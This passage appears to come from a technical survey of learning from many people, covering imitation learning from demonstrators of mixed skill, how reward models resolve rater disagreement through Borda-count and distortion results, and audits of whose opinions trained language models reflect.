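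Choosing the most common action can be a great advantage when demonstrators make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on human chess games, using only players below a chosen rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Players blunder in different ways, so taking the most popular move removes many of the blunders. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The researchers also prove that, if every player is equally likely to supply the move in each position, a model that reproduces the mixture exactly cannot do better than the best player, because it performs only as well as the players' average.

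A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its data. Diversity helped because it made the players' errors less alike. The same vote would also remove an unusual but good opening, since a move's popularity doesn't show why other players avoided it.

### Estimating who is skilled

Instead of leaving the weights to chance, a program can try to work out which demonstrators to trust. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without being told who is good at the task. Their program needs to know only which person made which demonstration. It assumes that one optimal policy, π*, lies behind everyone's behaviour, and that people depart from it by acting at random:

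πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n

Here n is the number of available actions and ρᵢ(s) is the expertise of demonstrator i in situation s, from 0 for someone who acts at random to 1 for someone who follows π* exactly. If there are two actions and the optimal one is to go left, a person with an expertise of 0.8 goes left 90 percent of the time. The method has four steps:

1. The program gives each situation a list of numbers for the skills it requires, and each demonstrator a list for how good that person is at each skill.
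2. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and converts the total into an expertise between 0 and 1.
3. It uses the formula to predict what each demonstrator would do.
4. It adjusts the lists and its estimate of π* together, so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible.

If the program set everyone's expertise to 1, this would be ordinary cloning.

The method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, with an average improvement of 7 percent. In the Square task, Beliaev and colleagues tried seven combinations of Robomimic's operators, and success averaged 61.6 percent with ordinary cloning and 66.4 percent with their method. But with all six operators together, the most mixed combination, both methods reached 78 percent. The method's estimates seem to follow the demonstrators' skill. When the researchers divided online chess players into five groups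 by rating, the method ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings, although its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

There is much less evidence that the method can identify which demonstrators are good at which tasks. For the human data, Beliaev and colleagues gave each demonstrator a single level of expertise, because letting it vary by situation brought no improvement. Letting it vary helped only in a simulation with three artificial demonstrators, each perfect at one task and mostly random at two others. When the demonstrators acted correctly 10 percent of the time outside their speciality, the learner scored 0.80, compared with 0.58 for the best of the three.

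People's mistakes are rarely random, and *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption that they are. It treats each person's data as a mixture of two behaviours that everyone shares, one optimal and one suboptimal, in proportions that vary between people. A program learns to predict who performed each action. If an action is typical of some demonstrators and rare among others, that helps show which behaviour it belongs to. The program alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating each person's share of optimal ones. The scores then serve as the reward for a new policy, which learns by trial and error while the program keeps refining the scores.

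Pan and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. The demonstrators' shares of optimal behaviour ranged from 10 to 90 percent, and the new method earned at least twice the reward of every other method that also had to learn from the unsorted data, including that of Beliaev and colleagues. It also performed best when no demonstrator was optimal more than 15 percent of the time. However, its policy could practise in the simulator, whereas the method of Beliaev and colleagues learns only from recordings. The researchers also used artificial demonstrators rather than people. They created all six by mixing actions from an early and a late version of the same trained program, so the data contained exactly the two behaviours that the method is designed to find.

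The method can also swap the labels for good and bad behaviour, because the data fit equally well either way. Pan and colleagues solved this by asking an expert to check five actions, and found that checking one is nearly always enough.

### Screening for compatibility

Expertise estimation sorts demonstrations after people have made them. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, instead intervene during recording. They first train a policy on one proficient operator's demonstrations, then check whether each action by a new person is compatible with it. The policy consists of five neural networks that each predict an action. If the predictions differ strongly, the program treats the situation as new and accepts any action. If they agree, the program compares the person's action with the prediction, and compatibility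 falls from 1 to 0 as the squared difference grows.

New demonstrators first watch five of the original operator's demonstrations to get a sense of that person's style. While they record their own, a light turns green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5 percent of a demonstration is completely incompatible, the program rejects it, replays the three worst moments and shows how the original operator handled similar ones.

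In one test, a robot arm learned to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator always tilted the pan forwards, and the policy trained on those demonstrations succeeded 60 percent of the time. Four people then added five demonstrations each in their own way, some tilting the pan sideways, and the average success rate fell to 30 percent. When they added five guided demonstrations each instead, the average was 85 percent. All four recorded their unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain some of the difference between 30 and 85. A simulated task avoided this problem by randomly assigning 16 people to guided or unguided recording. Guidance helped there too, but success only reached 15.7 percent, compared with 9.6 percent without guidance and 13.3 percent for the original policy.

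The unguided demonstrations did harm because a small number of them conflicted with what the policy had already learned. The demonstrators were not necessarily clumsy, since tilting a pan sideways is a good way to serve an egg. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the preferences in the first dataset as the "ground-truth". If the first operator pours cereal before milk, the program will steer everyone else towards doing the same. Gandhi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks where the choice does not matter to people.

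### When the difference is not skill

Burnwal and colleagues separate datasets whose experts perform at different levels from those whose experts behave in distinct ways. A program given only the actions may be unable to distinguish these two kinds of dataset, or a teacher's mistake from a preference.

Suppose the 30 drivers pass on the right because cyclists often use the gap on the left. If left and right are the only actions, the expertise formula fits the 100 drivers best when the optimal policy always passes on the left. The 70 drivers who did so get an expertise close to 1, and the other 30 get an expertise close to 0, as if they had chosen at random. Each pass on the right then has a probability of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 under ordinary cloning, so modelling the minority's choices as random fits their data better. The result would be the same if all 100 drivers had made ten passes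 each and never changed sides. A driver who chose at random would pass on the right ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, but the formula cannot represent a consistent difference in any other way. If one of the 30 supplied half of the data, the formula would instead rate the 70 who passed on the left as unskilled.

The version for continuous actions is less severe because it represents low expertise as a wider spread around the same set of actions, so a policy that can represent several separate actions might keep both sides. The approach of Pan and colleagues would probably separate the two groups well, but the expert who checks the actions would have to call one group's actions optimal. Compatibility screening would favor whichever side the first driver happened to pass on.

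Even labels that seem to describe skill can depend on what the researchers chose to measure. In the Square task, Guo and colleagues found that policies needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the Worse operators as from the Better ones to reach the same success rate within 25 seconds, but only 1.11 times as many within 100 seconds. Most of the gap therefore came from policies that completed the task but took longer, as their teachers had. In a second task, moving a can between bins, the figure fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of that gap did not depend on the time limit.

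Whether slowness is a fault depends on the task. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep differences in the path an operator chooses, which they regard as meaningful strategies, but remove differences in speed as noise. This improved performance by 15 percent. It seems a sensible choice for stacking boxes, but a careful demonstrator handing a cup of tea to a frail person may mean to teach the robot to move slowly.

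Developers still have a practical reason to prefer demonstrators who are alike. Guo and colleagues found that a dataset with equal numbers of demonstrations from the Better and Worse operators had to be 13 percent larger than expected from the value of each group's demonstrations alone. Drawing every demonstration equally often did not remove the need for extra data. Policies trained on 100 demonstrations from the inexperienced Worse operators succeeded 52 percent of the time within a limit of 100 seconds. Replacing half of those demonstrations with ones from the experienced Better operators lowered the success rate to 47 percent. These results come from four operators and two simulated tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other robots.

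Some variety in demonstrations is useful. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied the shapes of the demonstrated paths and found that success often rose with variety at first, then fell once the learner could no longer identify which strategy to follow. More variety mostly hurt a model already trained on a large amount of other robot data. A motion-planning program generated the simulated demonstrations, so those results reflect the effect of variety itself, not of differences between people.

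Giving the learner a label for the style of each demonstration can also prevent confusion. *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning* (2024) presents a method meant to learn a policy π(a | s, z), where z is the style. In the example of the 100 drivers, one value of z would make the car pass on the left and another would make it pass on the right, so the learner would not need to average the two or discard the smaller group. Somebody must still choose z when the car is on the road, just as somebody must choose whose reward to use when a developer trains a separate reward model for each group.

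### Who demonstrates for robots and cars

The number of demonstrators in well-known robot datasets varies widely. Beliaev and colleagues report that 54 people contributed to RoboTurk but only six to Robomimic's multi-person data. About one person in ten is left-handed, so a random group of six would have no left-handers 53 percent of the time, while a group of 54 would almost always have at least one. Six operators are enough to study how a learner handles differences between demonstrators, but far too few to show how people in general pick up a nut.

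For the largest collections, figures about the robots and locations are easier to find than figures about the demonstrators. Shi and colleagues describe Open X-Embodiment as having 2.4 million recordings from 22 types of robot, and DROID as covering 564 scenes in 52 buildings. AgiBot World has more than a million recordings from over 100 real-world scenarios, made by "skilled teleoperators" with a single type of robot. Readers cannot tell from these figures how many people gave the demonstrations or whether a few people gave most of them.

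Driving data can record people more directly, because every trip has a driver. Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 dataset of driving styles that covers 100 drivers and 2,200 kilometres. But according to Beliaev and colleagues, work with the driving simulator CARLA uses a mixture of human drivers and programs as demonstrators, and a program's habits come from whoever wrote or trained it.

Cost also affects who gets to demonstrate. Guo and colleagues calculate that, for the same success within 25 seconds, a Square dataset would be cheaper to build with the Worse operators only if they earned less than a third of the Better operators' hourly pay. Their demonstrations are less useful and take almost twice as long to record. A company that followed this calculation would usually hire a few practised operators with similar habits. That is reasonable for putting nuts on rods, but a robot that helps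 people eat or dress would then learn its pace and grip from people who may never have needed such help.

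## What does a reward model learn when raters disagree?

A standard reward model gives each answer a single number, so it cannot represent a disagreement the way a policy trained on demonstrations can, as with the learner that passed on the left 70 percent of the time. When raters want different things, fitting that number settles the disagreement one way or the other, usually without anyone having decided how it should be settled.

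### One reward for two groups

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. Group 1 values A above B by 3 units, and group 2 values B above A by 5. Everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, so a member of group 1 picks A 95 percent of the time and a member of group 2 picks it less than 1 percent of the time. If group 1 supplies 60 percent of the judgements and group 2 supplies the rest, the raters together pick A 57 percent of the time.

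The reward model learns only from these pooled choices. To predict that raters choose A 57 percent of the time, it must score A above B by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.574/0.426), which is 0.30. But giving A instead of B brings 60 percent of the raters a gain of 3 and the other 40 percent a loss of 5, an average loss of 0.2. If the aim is to maximise the raters' average reward, the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

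This happens because someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it more than 99 percent of the time, so a stronger preference can hardly change their choices. If group 2 preferred B by 50 units, the average loss from giving A would rise from 0.2 to 18.2, but the fitted reward would still favour A by 0.29.

Training then magnifies the gap. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often, and the penalty for moving away from that policy has weight β = 0.1. The table compares the 60:40 pool with an evenly divided one.

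| Group 1 : group 2 | Average gain from A over B | Raters pick A | Fitted reward favours | Trained policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60:40 | −0.2 | 57% | A by 0.30 | 95% |
| 50:50 | −1.0 | 48% | B by 0.08 | 31% |

Moving ten percent of the judgements from one group to the other changes the raters' choices by about nine percentage points and the finished model's choices by about 64. In a team of 40 contractors who each do the same amount of work, that means replacing four people from one group with four from the other. If a developer picked 40 raters at random from a population split evenly between the two groups, at least 24 would come from group 1 about 13 percent of the time.

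The fitted reward is higher for A whenever group 1 supplies more than about 52 percent of the judgements, but A is better on average only above 62.5 percent. Between these two figures, the reward model scores A higher even though A does more harm than good. Most real pairs get only one judgement, so the reward model has to learn the split from many similar prompts, some judged by one group and some by the other.

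### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not in the reward model's input. Group membership is hidden context in the example because the input does not identify the rater. A rater's random mistakes and the instructions the rater was following are also hidden context, as is the day of the week if it affects what people prefer.

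Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could pay for college.

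The raters' instructions can have a similar effect. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced one set of judgements on helpfulness and another on harmfulness, and developers often combine the two. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each set and one on both, then tested them on pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one in 52.4 percent of pairs. The model trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7 percent, but was no better than chance at predicting which of two ordinary replies people had found more helpful. The combined model scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1 percent of pairs and predicted the more helpful reply 68.2 percent of the time.

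These figures describe reward models rather than finished chatbots, and the conflict came from two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of people. But the experiment also showed that hidden context leaves traces in the data, so a developer who had lost the record of which instructions applied could still have noticed that something was missing. The researchers fitted a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer rather than a single one. In one version, the text of the conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined.

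Hidden context is easier to detect than to correct for. Suppose there were no groups and every rater valued A above B by 0.30 units. They would also pick A 57 percent of the time, so the pooled data would look exactly like the data from the 60:40 pool, even though A would now be the better answer on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons with hidden context, however many comparisons it receives.

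Knowing which judgements came from the same person would help distinguish these two cases. If each rater judged the pair twice, independently, members of the two groups would repeat their first choice 94 percent of the time, while raters with the mild shared preference would do so only 51 percent of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes related results, in which two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the mixture of preferences under some conditions on their structure.

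### Why the ranking follows the Borda count

With more than two answers, the pooled choices no longer translate directly into gaps in reward. Suppose the model can also give answer C, which both groups value 3 units below B. Group 1 ranks the answers A, B, C, while group 2 ranks them B, C, A, with C 2 units above A. In the 60:40 pool, raters choose A over B 57 percent of the time, A over C 65 percent and B over C 95 percent.

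The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of winning against the others. In an election with three candidates, it amounts to giving each voter's favourite two points and their second choice one.

- A's count is the average of 57 and 65, which is 61 percent.
- B's count is the average of 43 and 95, which is 69 percent.
- C's count is the average of 35 and 5, which is 20 percent.

B has the highest count, even though A would win a vote against either B or C. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward is 0.24 higher for B than for A. With β at 0.1 and a starting policy that gives A, B and C equally often, the trained policy gives B about 92 percent of the time, A about 8 percent, and C almost never. Without C, the trained policy gave A 95 percent of the time. Each group's preference between A and B is the same in both cases.

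Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general rule. Under hidden context, standard preference learning gives A a higher reward than B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. The proof needs unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer its own score. Halpern and colleagues give a short version, which has three steps:

1. At the best fit, the model predicts the right overall win rate for every answer. If A won more often than predicted, raising A's reward would improve the fit.
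2. The predicted win rate of an answer against a randomly chosen one depends only on its reward, and rises with it. The same curve applies to every answer, provided that a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie.
3. An answer with a higher win rate must therefore be further along the curve, so it has a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation used in the first step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

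In the example with C, the Borda count happened to choose the answer with the higher average value, but it can go wrong even when the majority and the average agree. In a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues construct, 60 percent of raters value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90 percent of raters and 1 to the other 10 percent, all of whom value A at 0. C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each alternative. B still has a higher Borda count than A, 65 percent to 60, because 90 percent of raters prefer B to C.

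The Borda count tends to favor answers that few people dislike. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, some options were worth the same to everyone, while others were worth a great deal to half the raters and nothing to the rest. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which gives the same score to a divisive option with an average value of 0.9 and an option that everyone values at 0.4. Hidden context does less damage when it adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently, because the learned order then normally matches the order of the averages.

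*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason, besides any deliberate safety training, why chat assistants can seem like "the safe average". That is a prediction from the theorem, and blandness has other possible causes, such as instructions to avoid giving opinions. Blandness is not always a fault. A reply to someone in mourning that nearly everyone finds acceptable may be a better default than one that comforts half of its readers and offends the other half.

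### Choices that change the winner

The Borda count depends on which answers raters see. If the developer draws answers at random from the model's output, B overtakes A once C makes up about a fifth of them. A model that often writes C in slightly different words could pass that point without any rater liking C more. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the standard method is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Someone still has to choose how the correction measures similarity.

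Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Some collect several judgements on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a reward to these labels ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win, known as the Copeland rule. With enough raters per pair, this puts A first in the example, because A beats both B and C. Training on the majority labels would therefore produce a model that mostly gives A, while training on the same raters' raw judgements would produce one that mostly gives B.

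Raters can influence the result by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If 28 percent of group 1 always chose C over B despite preferring B, A would return to the top. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a vulnerability, while Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, regard it as less pressing than in an election because there are so many possible answers and no single winner. A contractor who judges scattered pairs would find it hard to work out which false choice would help, though a group that had agreed in advance to mark down one kind of answer would find it much easier.

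Real reward models also violate the theorem's assumption that every answer has its own score. They compute scores from shared features, so raising the score of one answer raises the scores of others like it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a weighted sum of features cannot, in general, reproduce the Borda count. More surprisingly, Halpern and colleagues explain that, of two answers, such a model can give the lower score to the one every rater prefers. The fitting procedure chooses weights that best fit all the comparisons together, so it may get one unanimous pair wrong in order to predict many others better. The proof relies on a specially constructed case, so it doesn't show that this is common.

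### How much welfare can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a method can serve people on average when it learns only from comparisons. They put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the average value of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and at 4 people might get only a quarter of what was possible.

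The results depend on how strongly people's choices respond to the value they place on each answer. Gölz and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each person separately and multiply the gap between the two answers' values by a number η. When η is larger, people choose against their own preference less often. The two-group example fits this version with η at 5. Group 1 values A at 0.6 and B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. In the 60:40 pool, the average value is 0.36 for A and 0.40 for B, so a policy that always gives A falls short by a factor of only 1.11.

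The worst case is much worse, and the table gives the bounds for large η. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote, without fitting a reward model.

| Method | Policy free to move anywhere | Policy kept close to the starting one |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without any limit |
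| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

With η at 5, the exact limit in the bottom row is 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the achievable value. To see why, suppose that 9 percent of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 91 percent value A at 0 and each of a hundred other answers at 0.04. A's average value is about two and a half times that of any other answer. The minority almost always picks A, but the majority picks the other answer only slightly more than half the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest.

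The exponential result for RLHF needs a more unusual situation. Suppose η is 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in 10,000 value only B. Both A and B lose to C almost every time, but B loses very slightly less often because of its few supporters. If C appears in the comparisons more than about 21,000 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C outweigh those between A and B, and the fitted reward ranks B above A. This does no harm if the policy can give C. But if the starting policy almost never gives C, the penalty keeps it from moving toward C, and it chooses B over A even though A's average value is 500 times B's.

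### The 2026 reassessment

In that example, raters mostly judged an answer that the model would almost never write. Gölz and colleagues acknowledged that their proof relied on this mismatch, and left open what happens when the compared answers come from the starting policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper at the ICML machine learning conference. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is more a completion of the first than a rebuttal.

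Oko and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards, which are kept within a set range. In the setting they treat as representative, distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the starting policy gives it. Because of the logarithm, a mismatch of 20,000 to 1 gives a B of only about 10. When there is no mismatch, distortion is proportional to η, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

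The conference's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF can then be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. This is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, because a method can be close to the best achievable guarantee and still lose more than half of the possible value in the worst case. The theorem does remove the main reason to think disagreement alone could make RLHF fail catastrophically on average.

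Real training meets the condition to varying degrees. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's raters compared answers that its own models had written, which is fairly close to the matched case. A developer is further from it when training a new model on somebody else's published comparisons, or when deliberately collecting varied answers, as the Community Alignment researchers did. Gölz and colleagues raise a related concern about LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting the same formula to visitors' votes. LMArena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and for some patterns of uneven sampling, the top model could be far less useful on average than another on the list.

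Both papers also measure success by the average, which can hide a large loss to one group. In the 60:40 pool, the policy that gives A 95 percent of the time achieves about 90 percent of the best possible average value, but Group 2 gets less than 5 percent of what it would get from a policy that always gave B. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses this problem with guarantees for each group.

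### What voting theory rules out

A developer who dislikes the Borda count might look for a better rule, but voting theory puts limits on the search. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a shared ranking and always satisfy four modest conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, it ranks A above B.
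- Its order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why adding C reversed the order of A and B. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem applies to methods that choose only a winner.

Majority vote on each pair satisfies the third condition but may not produce a ranking. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. All three answers have the same Borda count, so a perfectly fitted reward would not favour any of them. Small random differences in sampling or training could break the tie, and a weak penalty would magnify the result. *Jackpot! Alignment as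 a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment with circular preferences among colours in which the RLHF policy ended up always giving one arbitrary colour.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) also applies Amartya Sen's theorem about conflicts between unanimity and individual rights. Suppose that Ann and Ben each have an assistant, and at most one of the two assistants may swear. Each person has the right to choose between having their own assistant swear and having neither swear. Ann most wants neither to swear, but she would rather put up with swearing from her own assistant than have Ben enjoy it from his. Ben would most like Ann's assistant to swear, then his own, and he likes silence least. Ann's right rules out her assistant swearing, and Ben's right rules out silence. The only option left is for Ben's assistant to swear, although both of them would prefer that Ann's did. Sen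 proved that a rule that accepts all possible preferences and respects unanimity can protect such a right for at most one person.

These theorems do not show that learning from many people is hopeless. Dai and Fleisig warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input cannot work, because which conditions matter depends on the decision. They also list several differences between RLHF and the elections that the theory describes:

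| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of candidates | All possible prompts and answers, of which raters see a sample |
| Voters | A fixed group, who often rank every candidate | Raters who may not represent the public and who each compare a few pairs |
| Result | One winner, or a few | A score for any answer, including ones nobody has rated |
| Test of success | Properties of the voting rule, or voters' satisfaction with the outcome | How well the scores predict judgements of new answers |

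Some of these differences make the problem harder. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) observes that the real alternatives are whole settings of a model's parameters. Raters never vote on these settings, and a vote on one answer can affect thousands of others. One difference makes the problem easier. Classical voting theory assumes people always choose the option they prefer, so a ballot doesn't show how strongly they prefer it, and the Borda count can have infinite distortion. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people with weak preferences sometimes choose the option they like less, and Gölz and colleagues show that this variation provides enough information to keep the distortion finite when the policy is free to move. The benefit depends on the formula being roughly right about how the strength of people's preferences affects their choices.

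Dai and Fleisig use only some of the conditions from voting theory. They leave out the rule that the majority's first choice must win, which has no obvious meaning when the result is a set of scores. They keep unanimity, but require it to hold for answers and raters outside the training data, which is stricter than what is normally required of a voting rule. They also adapt the Condorcet condition, under which an option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote must win. Their version compares the average strength of people's preferences instead of the number of people who prefer each option. In the two-group example, most raters in the 60:40 pool prefer A, but the average favours B by 0.2, so the two versions would require opposite rankings for the same raters.

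## Do trained models carry the views of their particular teachers?

In the two-group example, replacing four of the 40 hypothetical raters was enough to reverse the model's usual answer. It is harder to find out whether real models reflect the views of their raters. Most researchers have either compared a finished model's answers with different groups' opinions or checked whose choices a reward model predicts best. Both methods can show that a model matches some people's views better than others', but not why. To show that the raters caused the difference, a researcher has to train otherwise identical models on feedback from different people, which few have done.

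### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, on subjects from abortion to automation, and worked out how each of 60 demographic groups had answered. They then put each question to a model and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The similarity between a model and a group on one question is

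similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Movement is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

Suppose a poll asks how much easy access to guns contributes to gun violence. In one group, 50 percent answer "a great deal", 30 percent "a fair amount", 15 percent "not too much" and 5 percent "not at all". A model that always answers "a great deal" is at a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.75 from the group, so its similarity is 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75. A model that gives each answer a probability of 25 percent also has a similarity of 0.75. The two models therefore get the same score, even though one always gives the group's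 most popular answer and the other favors no answer.

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Models that had only learned to continue web text were closest to people with low incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic background. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, and the most recent of them matched the public less well than the older web-text models did. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and those who often attended religious services.

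Some of the mismatch came from excessive certainty. On questions that divided every group of people, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99 percent of the probability to a single answer, such as approval of Joe Biden. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with only the most common opinions in each group, it looked much more like liberals and moderates. RLHF with a weak penalty for departing from the original model can produce such certainty from a modest majority of raters.

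Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups these models resembled match the InstructGPT raters OpenAI surveyed, most of whom were young graduates. The match is imperfect, however, because few of these raters were American and more than a fifth were from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country, yet Muslims were among the religious groups the models resembled least. Training on human feedback also does not always cause such a shift, since AI21's version continued to resemble the web-text models.

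### Dialects, languages and countries

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) followed four chat models through their training. Each was built on Llama 2 or Mistral, which are both openly available. Three of the chat models could be tested before training, after learning from demonstrations, and again after learning from comparisons.

In one test, language models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and a partner guesses it, and had to guess the word themselves. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English. Before training, the models guessed about 5 to 8 percent of the words, with little difference between dialects. Learning from demonstrations raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Across the models,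 the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Learning from comparisons changed the results much less, so most of this gap arose before the models learned from any rater's preferences.

Although the developers meant to build English assistants, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested. For Tülu 2, one of the models, a likely reason is that 13 percent of its demonstrations were not in English, apparently by accident. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million demonstrations were in Bengali, and its Bengali performance fell on a second test, which involved finding answers in a passage.

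Ryan and colleagues compared models' opinions with public opinion in seven countries, using 245 poll questions. They measured similarity with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities but ignores the order of the answers. The base Llama 2 model was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, while its chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The gap in favor of American opinion grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordanian opinion and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to Chinese opinion. The other chat models showed similar trends. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States.

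More recent work still finds differences between groups, although they depend partly on the test. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treats a language model as an extra rater in content moderation and calculates what share of each group is among the quarter of human raters closest to it. When the researchers built the model's profile from three datasets other than the human raters' own, the model was consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. The closest groups varied from model to model when the profile came from the same dataset as the human raters.

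### Why resemblance does not identify the cause

It seems unlikely that middle-aged women in Australia and New Zealand trained most of these models. If models from different developers resemble the same group, the cause is more plausibly something the models share, such as web text, than the raters each developer hired.

For three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied, GPT-4 chose between the answers instead of human raters. These models still moved towards American opinion. GPT-4 may have passed on some of what OpenAI's raters had taught it, but it may also have passed on patterns from its original training text or followed the instructions it received for judging. We cannot tell which of these happened from the finished models' answers.

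*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) describes several groups who influence a model after its initial training on text, including raters, the people who organise their work and the people who write the specification for the model's behaviour. It also notes that models often fail to follow their specifications. A liberal answer about immigration might therefore come from liberal raters, from a rule about respecting immigrants that conservative raters applied faithfully, or from web text whose influence neither the raters nor the rule changed.

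Even a clear bias in a reward model may not reach the policy. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and used the reward model for a chat model called Starling to score 181 countries as answers. On average, it ranked the United States above 99.4 percent of the others. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' opinions, where 1 would be a perfect match. But after training with this reward model, Starling ranked the countries much as the original Mistral model did, and not much like the reward model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that if the training prompts did not include questions like these, the reward model's scores for countries could not have affected the policy.

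### Auditing reward models

An audit of a reward model at least examines the part of training meant to represent the raters. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine reward models on the ratings in PRISM. They used participants' scores to form pairs of answers and counted how often the reward model preferred the same answer as the participant. For each characteristic, such as age, they then subtracted the lowest group agreement rate from the highest.

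| Characteristic | Gap between best- and worst-served group, across nine reward models | Models with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 points | 9 |
| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 points | 8 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 points | 8 |
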